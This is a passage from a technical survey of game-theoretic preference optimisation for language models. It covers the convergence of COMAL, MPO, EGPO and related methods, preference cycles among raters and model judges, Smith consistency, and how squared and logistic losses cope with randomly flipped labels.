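Exploitability rises slightly in the third round even though the divergence keeps falling, so a developer who tracked only win rates could wrongly conclude that the policy was getting worse.

The published version, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), proves that the last policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate for this outer loop, and it assumes that some Nash policy uses every response the starting model can produce. That is unlikely for a language model, which can produce nonsense that loses to everything. The inequality above holds without this assumption, as long as the starting model can produce every response that π* uses. A further theorem allows approximate solutions to each regularised game if each round makes enough progress.

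On their three-response cycle, COMAL was the only method tested that reached the Nash policy. For language models, Liu and colleagues use INPO to solve each regularised game and update the reference every six iterations, or one pass through 64,000 prompts. The extra cost per iteration is a few percent, and 18 iterations took about 100 hours on eight GPUs. The training judge also scored the results, on AlpacaEval's prompts:

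| COMAL's opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.3% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |

These wins aren't evidence about how the method handles cycles, because the judge's preferences couldn't form any. The judge averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight. Let d₁ and d₂ be the first response's reward minus the second's under each model. The first response wins more than half the time when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as d₁ + d₂ > 0. The response with the higher total reward therefore always wins more than half the time, so the preferences can't cycle. No single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the mixture's probabilities, but each prompt still has a best response (or several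 tied ones).

With Llama, iterative IPO and INPO got much worse after six iterations, even at their best penalty setting. A preference cycle can't be the cause. COMAL avoided the collapse, but its step size was also cut from 500 to 10 after the sixth iteration. The two INPO runs used one step size throughout, so INPO was not tested with the same cut and a fixed reference. The Qwen comparison is easier to interpret because all the methods kept the same setting. With GPT-4 as judge, COMAL's advantage mostly disappeared. On Arena-Hard with Llama, it scored 41.3, against 43.8 for iterative IPO and 41.0 for INPO.

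The 2024 version of the COMAL paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 iterations, using a pairwise judge whose preferences can form cycles. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass through the prompts, after the other methods had begun to decline. But its best checkpoint beat INPO's best only 51.3% of the time, which is within sampling error of 50% for a test of about 800 prompts.

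Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO). They call the reference a magnet and replace it with the current policy at fixed intervals. They build on a theorem that the divergence from each regularised solution shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step if η is small enough. They prove that the sequence of solutions converges to a Nash policy of the original game, but again give no convergence rate. The proofs assume exact gradients and policies that can take any value.

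Unlike the algorithm in the proof, the paper's practical algorithm freezes both the opponent and the reference between updates. If training converges within a round, the policy becomes the best response to π_k with a penalty for moving away from π_k, which is the unregularised multiplicative-weights step with η = 1/τ. In the example at τ = 0.1, one such round raises the divergence from the Nash policy from 0.143 to 0.356, whereas a COMAL round lowers it to 0.061. Stopping the round early only makes the step away from the Nash policy smaller. Using one frozen network as both opponent and reference saves memory, but the method loses the convergence guarantee when preferences form a cycle.

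It does work well when the opponent merely needs to keep up. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer more safely. A separate cost model, for which lower is safer, scored it as follows on one of their two test sets:

| Model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 |
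| Penalty added to the reward instead, round 3 | −4.81 |

The third-round model won 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 9.6%, as judged by GPT-4o. Updating the reference also worked clearly better than keeping it fixed. The variant in the last row of the table is equivalent in theory but performed much worse, although it also used a penalty coefficient ten times smaller. Gains in general ability were small. Four rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

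Nash Prox moves one reference and keeps another. Tiapkin and colleagues start from the problem that a network's weights affect many responses at once, so the loss is no longer convex in what training adjusts. They first analyse self-play policy gradients, which produce the same sample gradients as online IPO apart from scaling and clipping. The last policy approaches the regularised solution if

τm ≥ G²,

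where G bounds how fast the policy changes with the weights, and m measures how reliably a large exploitability produces a large gradient. The condition is needed because each update also changes the policy's best response. If the penalty is too weak, the target may move faster than the policy can follow.

Their remedy adds a second penalty, for distance from an earlier version of the policy, and periodically updates that version. This penalty and its gradient vanish once the policy stops changing, so the penalty affects the path of training without changing the solution. The combined method converges with high probability for any positive τ. Unlike COMAL, it keeps the penalty for distance from the original π_ref, so it reaches the regularised solution rather than the unregularised one.

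The analysis allows noisy comparisons and parametrised policies, which brings it closer to practice than the other analyses. Its regularity conditions hold for a simple softmax policy with suitable clipping and for some richer families, but nobody has verified them for a large language model. For self-play without the second penalty, the analysis of noisy comparisons also uses batch sizes proportional to the step number, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of steps. Nash Prox approximates the second reference with a moving average of the policy's weights, which requires storing one more frozen network. Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive results on synthetic games and in language-model training.

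### Looking ahead before stepping

A COMAL round needs the new policy as its own opponent, which is why it contains an inner loop. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) replaces that loop with a guess. Zhou and colleagues take a trial step against the current policy, then return to the starting point and take the real step against the trial policy:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) π_t(y)^(1−ητ) exp( η P(y beats π_t) )
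π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) π_t(y)^(1−ητ) exp( η P(y beats π_{t+1/2}) )

The trial step reverses the drift even without a penalty. The trial policy beats π_t, so responses drawn from π_t have a negative average advantage against it. For small η, this lowers the divergence from an interior Nash policy by about η²/2 times the variance of the advantages, whereas plain self-play raises it by about the same amount. In the example with η = 1, the divergence falls from 0.1429 to 0.1404 instead of rising to 0.1455.

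With a penalty, the divergence from the regularised solution shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the last policy reaches a duality gap of at most ε in the original game in order 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. These results assume one adjustable logit per response. Random errors in the estimated win rates leave the convergence rate unchanged but add an error floor of order σ²/(ητ²), where σ² measures their variance. Approaching the original game requires a small τ, which raises this floor. At a fixed step size, reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the floor by 100.

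Each EGPO update needs two sets of samples, comparisons and gradients, and the developer must keep the old weights during the trial step, but there is no inner problem to solve. Zhou and colleagues write each half-step as a single gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss. A softmax gradient ordinarily scales each response's change by its probability, but the theoretical step doesn't. Removing the scaling exactly requires sampling responses uniformly, which Tiapkin and colleagues call impractical when the responses are sentences, so a language-model version must approximate the step. Zhou and colleagues report that EGPO beat its baselines in tests with equal numbers of training epochs, as measured by the preference function used as ground truth.

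ONPO, which INPO's developers proposed in 2025, looks ahead without a trial step. It uses optimistic mirror descent, which predicts the next opponent from the last two. In a common form of the method, the win rate in the exponent becomes

2P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}).

A developer can reuse the previous round's estimates, so each round needs only one new set of comparisons. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, ONPO needs on the order of 1/ε steps, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary self-play, but this guarantee covers only the average policy. That restriction may be a limit of the analysis, since Munos and colleagues point to an earlier proof of last-iterate convergence for a closely related optimistic method.

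| Method | What the theory covers | Main assumptions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Last policy, regularised game | One probability per response, exact win rates | Sampling from a mixture of two models |
| COMAL | Last policy, original game, no rate | The same, plus a Nash policy that uses every response | Several training iterations per reference update |
| MPO | Last policy, original game, no rate | One probability per response, exact gradients, an opponent that keeps moving | One frozen network in practice |
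| Nash Prox | Last policy, regularised game | Parametrised policy with regularity conditions, noisy comparisons allowed | A second frozen reference |
| EGPO | Last policy, both games | One logit per response, noise allowed | Twice the samples and gradients per update |
| ONPO | Average policy, original game | Exact updates | Stored estimates from the previous round |

### What the theorems leave out

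All of these results concern the preference probabilities used in training. If those probabilities come from a preference model fitted to a finite number of human choices, the policy converges to the solution of the game defined by that model, so the model's errors carry over to the policy. More training steps don't correct them.

Regression adds further errors. Training takes a limited number of gradient steps towards each target, and the resulting network defines the next target, so the errors can accumulate, as Zhou and colleagues point out. COMAL's theorem allows for some error, but a developer cannot directly check whether a round made enough progress, because that depends on the distance to an unknown solution.

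The step sizes in the experiments are also far outside the range the theory covers. In COMAL's first six iterations, η was 500 and ητ was 1/3, so τ was about 0.0007. With ητ fixed at 1/3, exact steps in the three-response example converge only if τ is above about 0.05. At η = 500, a small deviation would grow about fiftyfold in one step. The real runs didn't behave this way, partly because their judge had no cycles and partly because a few epochs of training don't complete a step that large. Their stability therefore depended on the learning rate and the length of training, which are not part of the theorems.

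Training on samples can also miss an important answer that the policy rarely gives, as Nan and colleagues showed for INPO. The exact updates avoid this because they change the probability of every response. INPO's labels require independently sampled responses, but COMAL trains on only the best and worst of five.

Finally, the training runs are short. With τ = 0.1 and the largest step size it allows, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in divergence after about 470 exact steps on a single regularised game. They trained their language models for six iterations on each of three games, and Wang and colleagues ran three or four rounds. Both teams evaluated the trained models against rival models or on benchmarks, but neither trained an opponent to exploit the final policy.

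## What the trained policy does with a cycle

If training reaches the Nash policy of a cyclic game, the model gives different answers to the same prompt, each with a fixed probability. Whether this serves users well depends on which answers it mixes, how well win rates reflect what people want, and whether the cycle was real.

### When the policy mixes

The Nash policy can always give the same response even when preferences contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth narrowly beats each of them, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. The paper proves that, when no two responses tie, the Nash policy always gives a response y if and only if y beats all the others. The "only if" part holds because a policy that always gives y loses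 to any response that beats y, and a Nash policy never loses.

When the policy mixes responses, it uses at least three. If it used only two, one would beat the other and so win more than half the time against the mixture.

These results describe the game without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy mixes responses even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose there are only two responses, and one beats the other 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference, the regularised Nash policy gives the better response only 73% of the time. Varied answers from a trained model are therefore not evidence that raters' preferences cycle.

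### How often a panel of raters produces a cycle

Liu and colleagues also ask how likely cycles are. They assume that each of m raters, with m at least 3, has a strict ranking of all n responses and forms it independently of the others. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. The chance that the majority verdicts contain a cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

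With three raters, three responses form a cycle only if the raters hold the three rotations of one order, as in Condorcet's paradox. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them cycles is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 85% with 99 responses and at least about 99.7% with 300.

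The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight λ(y), and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of responses n grows. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls like 1/√n with three raters and like 1/n with any even number of raters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability still falls to zero if a minority of raters, for example 49 out of 101, rank however they like.

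Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences, but their theorem shows only that the votes of a small panel will probably cycle. Under the Luce model they assume, a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′ with probability λ(y) / ( λ(y) + λ(y′) ). This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with score log λ(y), so P(y beats y′) has no cycle in the population as a whole. The cycles come from asking only m people. If the weights λ differ, the cycles disappear from any fixed set of responses as m grows.

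### Which responses the mixture can contain

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. A Condorcet winner forms the Smith set by itself. In the three-response example, the set contains A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if it outputs only responses from this set.

Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, the Nash policy is Smith consistent, meaning it only gives responses from the Smith set. If a policy sometimes answered from outside the set, an opponent could copy it but redraw whenever the answer fell outside. This opponent would tie against the policy's inside answers and beat its outside ones, so the policy would lose overall, which a Nash policy cannot do. The Nash policy doesn't have to use the whole set, however. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which the only Nash policy gives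 three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

Shi and colleagues work out which other payoffs have this property. Let a player earn Ψ(q) when its response has preference probability q against the opponent's. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every q, and Ψ(q) < Ψ(1/2) for q < 1/2.

The equation makes the game symmetric, and the inequality makes losing a majority cost something. The win rate and the log-odds both qualify. So does a payoff that records only which response has the majority, even though it jumps at 1/2. In the three-response example, these payoffs lead to different mixtures:

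| Payoff | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Best single response against it | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) | all tie | 50% |
| Log-odds | (0.12, 0.25, 0.64) | B | 51.7% |
| Majority winner only | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | A | 56.7% |

Smith consistency therefore limits which responses appear but not how often.

Squaring the win rate breaks the symmetry condition. Suppose there are two cycles, an upper and a lower, with three responses each. Each response beats the next one in its own cycle 90% of the time, and every upper response beats every lower response 55% of the time. With squared win rates as the payoff, the first player's Nash policy draws 26% of its responses from the lower cycle. Squaring rewards lopsided win rates, which occur only within a cycle, so the first player gains by choosing a response from the same cycle as the opponent's.

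The Nash policy stays inside the true Smith set however badly a preference model misjudges the margins, provided the model gets every majority right and its probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. But a small error can reverse a close majority. The Smith set can also be too large to be useful. Liu and colleagues note that if independent coin tosses decided every pair, the set would almost certainly contain every response when n is large. They see this as a chance to preserve every preference, but Smith consistency would then not rule out any response.

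### Matching the split among raters

If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the Nash policy always gives the first. Preference matching is a stricter standard of diversity. Under Bradley–Terry, it requires the policy to give each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which here means 51% and 49%.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ achieves this. Their theorem covers any payoff that is constant when the two responses are identical and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, provided the function does not depend on the number of responses. It also requires the target to be the game's only solution. A unique solution that gives every response some probability must have the same payoff against every opposing response. This must still hold when the target shifts a little probability from one response to another, and no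 candidate function satisfies the resulting equations.

The paper notes that letting the payoff depend on n, the number of possible responses, avoids the theorem, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown. A KL penalty also avoids the theorem, which covers only the unregularised game. If the payoff is the log-odds, preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the reference is uniform and τ = 1, the fixed-point equation gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which is the target. But a real reference policy is far from uniform, so its probabilities would distort the match.

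### What a win says about satisfaction

A vote records which response a user prefers but not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss in utility with a ratio called distortion. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 and picks y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where β sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. To find a method's distortion, they divide the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces, and take the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations.

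With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is

(β/2) (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

or about β/2 when β is large. No method can guarantee less if each user supplies one comparison. Without a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based training is at most the square of this figure, and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for reward-based training, no KL limit |
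|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because σ flattens as the difference in utility grows. At β = 5, small differences change the probability of a user's choice at a rate of 1.25 per unit, but a full unit moves it only 0.49 from 0.5. Strong preferences are therefore underweighted by a factor of up to 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5. Nash learning incurs this factor only once because its policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility.

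When both methods must stay within a KL limit, the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't change, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, almost every comparison involves one popular response that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The reward model ranks the other two responses by their results against the popular one and puts them in the wrong order. The KL limit largely restricts the trained policy to those two. The example requires a data policy very unlike the reference. If the two policies are the same, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about β, so the exponential gap may not arise in ordinary training.

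Their analysis also shows that tied responses can have very different average utilities. Suppose that β = 5 and that about 20% of users value response X at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The exact split can be chosen so that all responses tie, yet X has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. With slightly fewer supporters, X would lose to every other response and the Nash policy would never give it.

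### Whether a model should randomise

Liu and colleagues favour mixtures because a model that always gives the same answer suppresses the views of everyone who prefers another. They consider this especially harmful when a prompt asks for an opinion. A Nash mixture also protects the developer, since no majority prefers a rival answer to it.

However, the mixture does not represent raters in proportion to their numbers. In the earlier example, 45% of raters rank A over B over C, 20% rank B over C over A, and 35% rank C over A over B. The Nash policy gives C 60% of the time, although only 35% of raters rank C first.

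| Policy | Users who get their favourite | Users who get their last choice | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 45% | 20% | 55% |
| Nash policy, (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) | 36.5% | 36.5% | 50% |
| In proportion to first choices, (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) | 36.5% | 31.8% | 54% |

Always answering A gives more users their favourite and fewer their last choice than the Nash policy does. One argument for the Nash policy is that 55% of users would rather have C than A. Counts of first and last choices also depend on which other answers are listed, so adding a near-copy of one answer can change them.

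Mixing also means that two people who ask the same question can get opposite advice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that a user receives only one sampled response, so a model can look stable on average while individual conversations differ. The defence of mixing is that a question with a right answer shouldn't produce a cycle. The Nash policy always gives the right answer if the judge prefers it to every other, but this requires the judge to know the facts.

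Resistance to exploitation matters more to a developer whose model competes in head-to-head tests than to a user who asks once and never sees a competing answer. It also matters more to a developer who retrains repeatedly and could otherwise keep moving around the preference cycle.

The Nash policy can also mix only bad answers, as it does when three false answers form a cycle and the model has nothing better. Reward models trained on comparisons also fail to show when every answer is bad, because adding a constant to every score changes no comparison. A developer can reduce the problem by including a refusal among the responses. If raters prefer the refusal to each false answer, it is a Condorcet winner and the policy gives it every time.

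When the cycle comes from disagreement between groups, the model may not need to randomise. In the example above, each group has a consistent ranking, so if the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, the model can give every user their favourite. This doesn't work when a single judge's own verdicts cycle.

### How common real cycles are

Apparent cycles easily arise by chance. If raters had no preferences and a separate odd-sized panel judged each pair, the majority verdicts would form a cycle in a quarter of triples. Telling a 55% majority from an even split takes roughly 400 judgments per pair, or 1,200 per triple, but preference datasets usually record one judgment per pair.

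The evidence on people mostly shows that cycles exist. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data, and psychologists have studied intransitive choices by individuals since Amos Tversky's 1969 work. Neither measures how often people's preferences between language-model answers cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. They found cycles about 6% of the time, but real populations may not resemble random ones. The 57% figure from the Stackelberg experiments came from an artificial preference function and a search through 1,140 triples per prompt.

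According to Chawla and colleagues, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that intransitive verdicts from model judges make the ranking of models depend on the baseline they are compared with. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which compare every model with the same baseline.

Chawla and colleagues tried to separate structure from noise. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, potential victims in driverless-car dilemmas, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with random letters as labels. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Any judge that compares one fixed score per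 item, plus independent noise, meets this condition.

In nearly every case, the models violated it more than noise alone would explain. The violations remained when the wording and order were held fixed, so position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, can't account for them. The excess ranged from 0.0002 in average win probability for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the dilemmas. The noise estimate relies on an approximation that works best when items have similar scores, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

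These violations can occur without a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the condition fails but the ranking A, B, C still matches all three preferences. The study does show at least one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

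Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's answers come from several consistent rankings, and that one ranking governs each answer. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives. Fitting human judgments of the dilemmas gave three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the largest weight protects children and pregnant women, and the next protects people of high status. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce a similar pattern and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings.

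The preference game depends only on P, so a cycle produced by a mixture affects it in the same way as any other cycle. The source of the cycle does matter when choosing a remedy. The three probabilities in a cycle produced by a mixture sum to at most 2, as noted earlier, so a total reliably above 2 points to a judge that is itself inconsistent.

On factual questions, the several rankings seem to reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. If such errors form a cycle, a policy trained on the judge's verdicts will randomise between true and false answers.

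### Preference models that can store a cycle

A network that reads two responses together can represent any cycle, but comparing K responses with one another takes K(K − 1)/2 readings. The General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response once and turns it into a vector v(y) of 2d numbers. The log-odds that y beats y′ are then

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′),

where W is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. This makes s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y), so the probabilities for the two orders always sum to 1. With two numbers per response, each response can be a point on a circle, and it beats the points in the half-circle ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle.

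*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score to give the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

In the three-response example, with all three responses equally common, the scores are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C. Subtracting the score differences from the pairwise log-odds leaves 1.15 for A over B, B over C and C over A. A circle can represent this remainder exactly, and the remainder is the log-odds counterpart of the circular residual that IPO discards.

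The paper argues that GPM can fail to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. This is true when d = 1, because no point on a circle can beat points all the way around it. But if the model only has to preserve the wins around the cycle, four numbers per response are enough for a cycle of any length. Two place its members on a circle, and two put the dominant response above them all. The paper's claim that for any fixed d some cycle rules out such a response is then too strong. If vectors may have any length, an ordinary score r(y) is also a special case of GPM, with (r(y), 1) as the vector. HRC therefore makes a ranking easier to learn, but a slightly larger GPM could represent everything that HRC can.

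HRC scored higher than Bradley–Terry and GPM on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with a gain of 1.23% when built on Gemma-2B-it. Policies were also trained with a version of SPPO that starts from the transitive part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part. The best of these reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Neither benchmark tests cyclic preferences separately, so the gains may come from a better fit to transitive preferences.

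### Solving the game when the prompt arrives

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. The policy samples n candidate answers, a preference model compares every pair, and a linear programme finds the Nash mixture over the candidates. The system then samples one answer from that mixture. With 20 candidates this takes 190 comparisons, or 380 if each pair is compared in both orders, although GPM or HRC would need to process each candidate only once.

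In the three-response example, with candidates drawn from a uniform reference, this procedure returns A, B and C with probabilities (0.29, 0.32, 0.39) when n = 3 and (0.15, 0.29, 0.56) when n = 10. The exact solution is (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). When n = 2, the procedure reproduces the uniform reference, because each response beats one rival and loses to the other.

The method needs no training, so its result doesn't depend on whether training converges, and a developer can change the preference model at any time. It also limits how far the answers move from the reference. An answer can appear only if it is among the n candidates drawn, so its probability is at most n times its reference probability, and the KL divergence is at most log n. For 20 candidates, this bound is about 3.0.

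The same limit is the mixture's main weakness. An answer that the reference gives one time in a thousand will be among 20 candidates only 2% of the time, so the mixture offers little protection against a rival that gives this answer regularly. Training can make such an answer common, and it requires the comparisons only once instead of at every prompt.

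## How robust the squared losses are

A squared preference loss handles nearly certain preferences better than DPO's logistic loss, and it preserves the relative strengths of preferences when raters make random mistakes. However, it is more sensitive to which pairs the data contain. Neither loss protects a policy when the preference probabilities themselves are wrong, and the methods that try to do so add requirements to training a single policy.

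### Nearly certain preferences

DPO gives an infinite reward to a response that always wins. Unanimous preferences are rare, but most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference in them look unanimous.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every minimiser of the DPO loss makes the preferred response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the reference. A larger τ only slows the approach to this solution.

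IPO's target is finite, so at τ = 0.1 a single label pulls the log-ratio difference h only as far as 5. IPO is also less sensitive to small changes near certainty. When the number of raters who prefer y rises from 99 of 100 to all 100, the margin rises from 0.49 to 0.50, while the log-odds rise from 4.6 to infinity.

Fisch and colleagues identify another problem, which the finite target doesn't prevent. Some minimisers of the DPO loss move nearly all the probability to responses that never appear in the data, so even the preferred responses become very unlikely. IPO has such minimisers too, because its loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair but not their sum.

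### Labels flipped at random

Suppose raters mistakenly reverse each label with probability ε, regardless of which responses they are comparing. The recorded preference probability is then

P_ε(y beats y′) = (1 − ε) P(y beats y′) + ε( 1 − P(y beats y′) ).

Subtracting one half gives

P_ε(y beats y′) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)( P(y beats y′) − 1/2 ).

Randomly flipping each label with probability ε shrinks every margin, and therefore every difference in average win rate, by a factor of 1 − 2ε. IPO divides these differences by τ, so the flips have the same effect as replacing τ with τ/(1 − 2ε). The trained policy stays closer to the reference, but ranking the responses by their probability relative to the reference gives the same order. In the three-response example with even data and τ = 0.1, flipping 20% of labels changes the IPO policy from (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) to (0.46, 0.17, 0.37).

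The Nash policy of the unregularised game doesn't change, because it depends only on whether each response beats it more or less than half the time. The regularised Nash policy changes from (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) to (0.33, 0.21, 0.46), as if τ had risen from 0.1 to 0.167. Always answering C then beats this policy 54.6% of the time under the true preferences, up from 53.6%.

The logistic loss fits log-odds, which shrink unevenly when labels are flipped. The table shows the effect of flipping 20% of labels. Dividing each number in the table by τ gives the target for h.

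| P(y beats y′) | Margin, before and after | Share kept | Log-odds, before and after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10, 0.06 | 60% | 0.41, 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.40, 0.24 | 60% | 2.20, 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.49, 0.29 | 60% | 4.60, 1.35 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30 | 60% | infinite, 1.39 | – |

Strong preferences therefore lose more under DPO than weak ones. With independent pairs and full coverage, DPO still ranks the responses correctly, since it ranks them by average win rate and random flips don't change that order.

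A developer who knows ε can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

( (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w) ) / (1 − 2ε).

Here L(y_w, y_l) is the loss when y_w is the preferred response. Putting the squared loss into the same formula gives, up to a constant,

( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/( 2τ(1 − 2ε) ) )².

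For IPO, the correction amounts to choosing a smaller τ. With 20% of labels flipped and τ = 0.1, the correction raises the target from 5 to 8.3. The corrected logistic loss is harder to use. When a pair has only one label, this loss falls without limit as h grows, because the subtracted term keeps growing after the other term is close to zero.

Correcting the target doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Flips at rate ε shrink the margin by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so estimating it to the same relative accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2. The flip rate is also hard to know. The *Guide* puts most real rates between 5% and 20%, while other work cites studies that found 20% to 40%.

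### A stricter definition of noise tolerance

That higher range comes from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, who also prove that IPO is not noise-tolerant. This doesn't contradict the result above, because they call a loss noise-tolerant only if noisy data give exactly the same minimiser as clean data. DPO isn't noise-tolerant in this sense either. Their counterexample for IPO is a single pair whose clean label never varies. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves IPO's minimiser from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), or from 5 to 3 when τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The policy still favours the right response, but less strongly.

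Liang and colleagues propose the loss σ( −τ h(y_w, y_l) ), whose values for the two possible labels of a pair always add up to 1. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the average loss becomes (1 − 2ε) times the clean average, plus ε, so the minimiser doesn't change. The squared loss lacks this guarantee because its two values add up to 2h² + 1/(2τ²), which depends on the policy.

The loss ignores how strong a preference is. A 51% majority and a 99% majority both push h to infinity, the behaviour that IPO was designed to avoid. On evenly spread data from the three-response example, this loss produces the ranking C over A over B, which contradicts only the preference with the smallest margin. The policy then always answers C, which loses to B 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues add a small amount of the DPO loss to soften the result. They also discard the 20% of comparisons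 with the highest loss and generate replacements.

Their experiments, from 2024, also compared DPO and IPO directly. They flipped labels in three datasets, trained two models with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with a fixed set of alternatives. The win rates were:

| Model and dataset | DPO, no flips and 40% flipped | IPO, no flips and 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6%, 82.7% | 88.5%, 82.9% |
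| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8%, 65.8% | 68.7%, 61.7% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0%, 49.6% | 62.0%, 45.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5%, 54.0% | 59.8%, 50.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1%, 44.7% | 51.8%, 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8%, 35.2% | 54.2%, 51.6% |

IPO lost less than DPO in three cases and more in the other three. It lost less on average, but only because of the last row. The researchers chose τ on clean data and kept it when they added flips. Flips act like a larger τ, so retuning might have recovered some of the lost points. Adding the noise-tolerant term to DPO, without the filtering, cut the drop for Mistral on UltraFeedback from 7.9 points to 2.9.

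Later work treats the choice between squared and logistic losses as secondary. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a noise-handling method to four existing losses, including those of DPO and IPO. It reports improvements for all four, of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4% on Arena-Hard. So explicit noise handling can still improve on IPO's squared loss. The method is guaranteed to find the true noise level only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

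### Noise that varies between pairs

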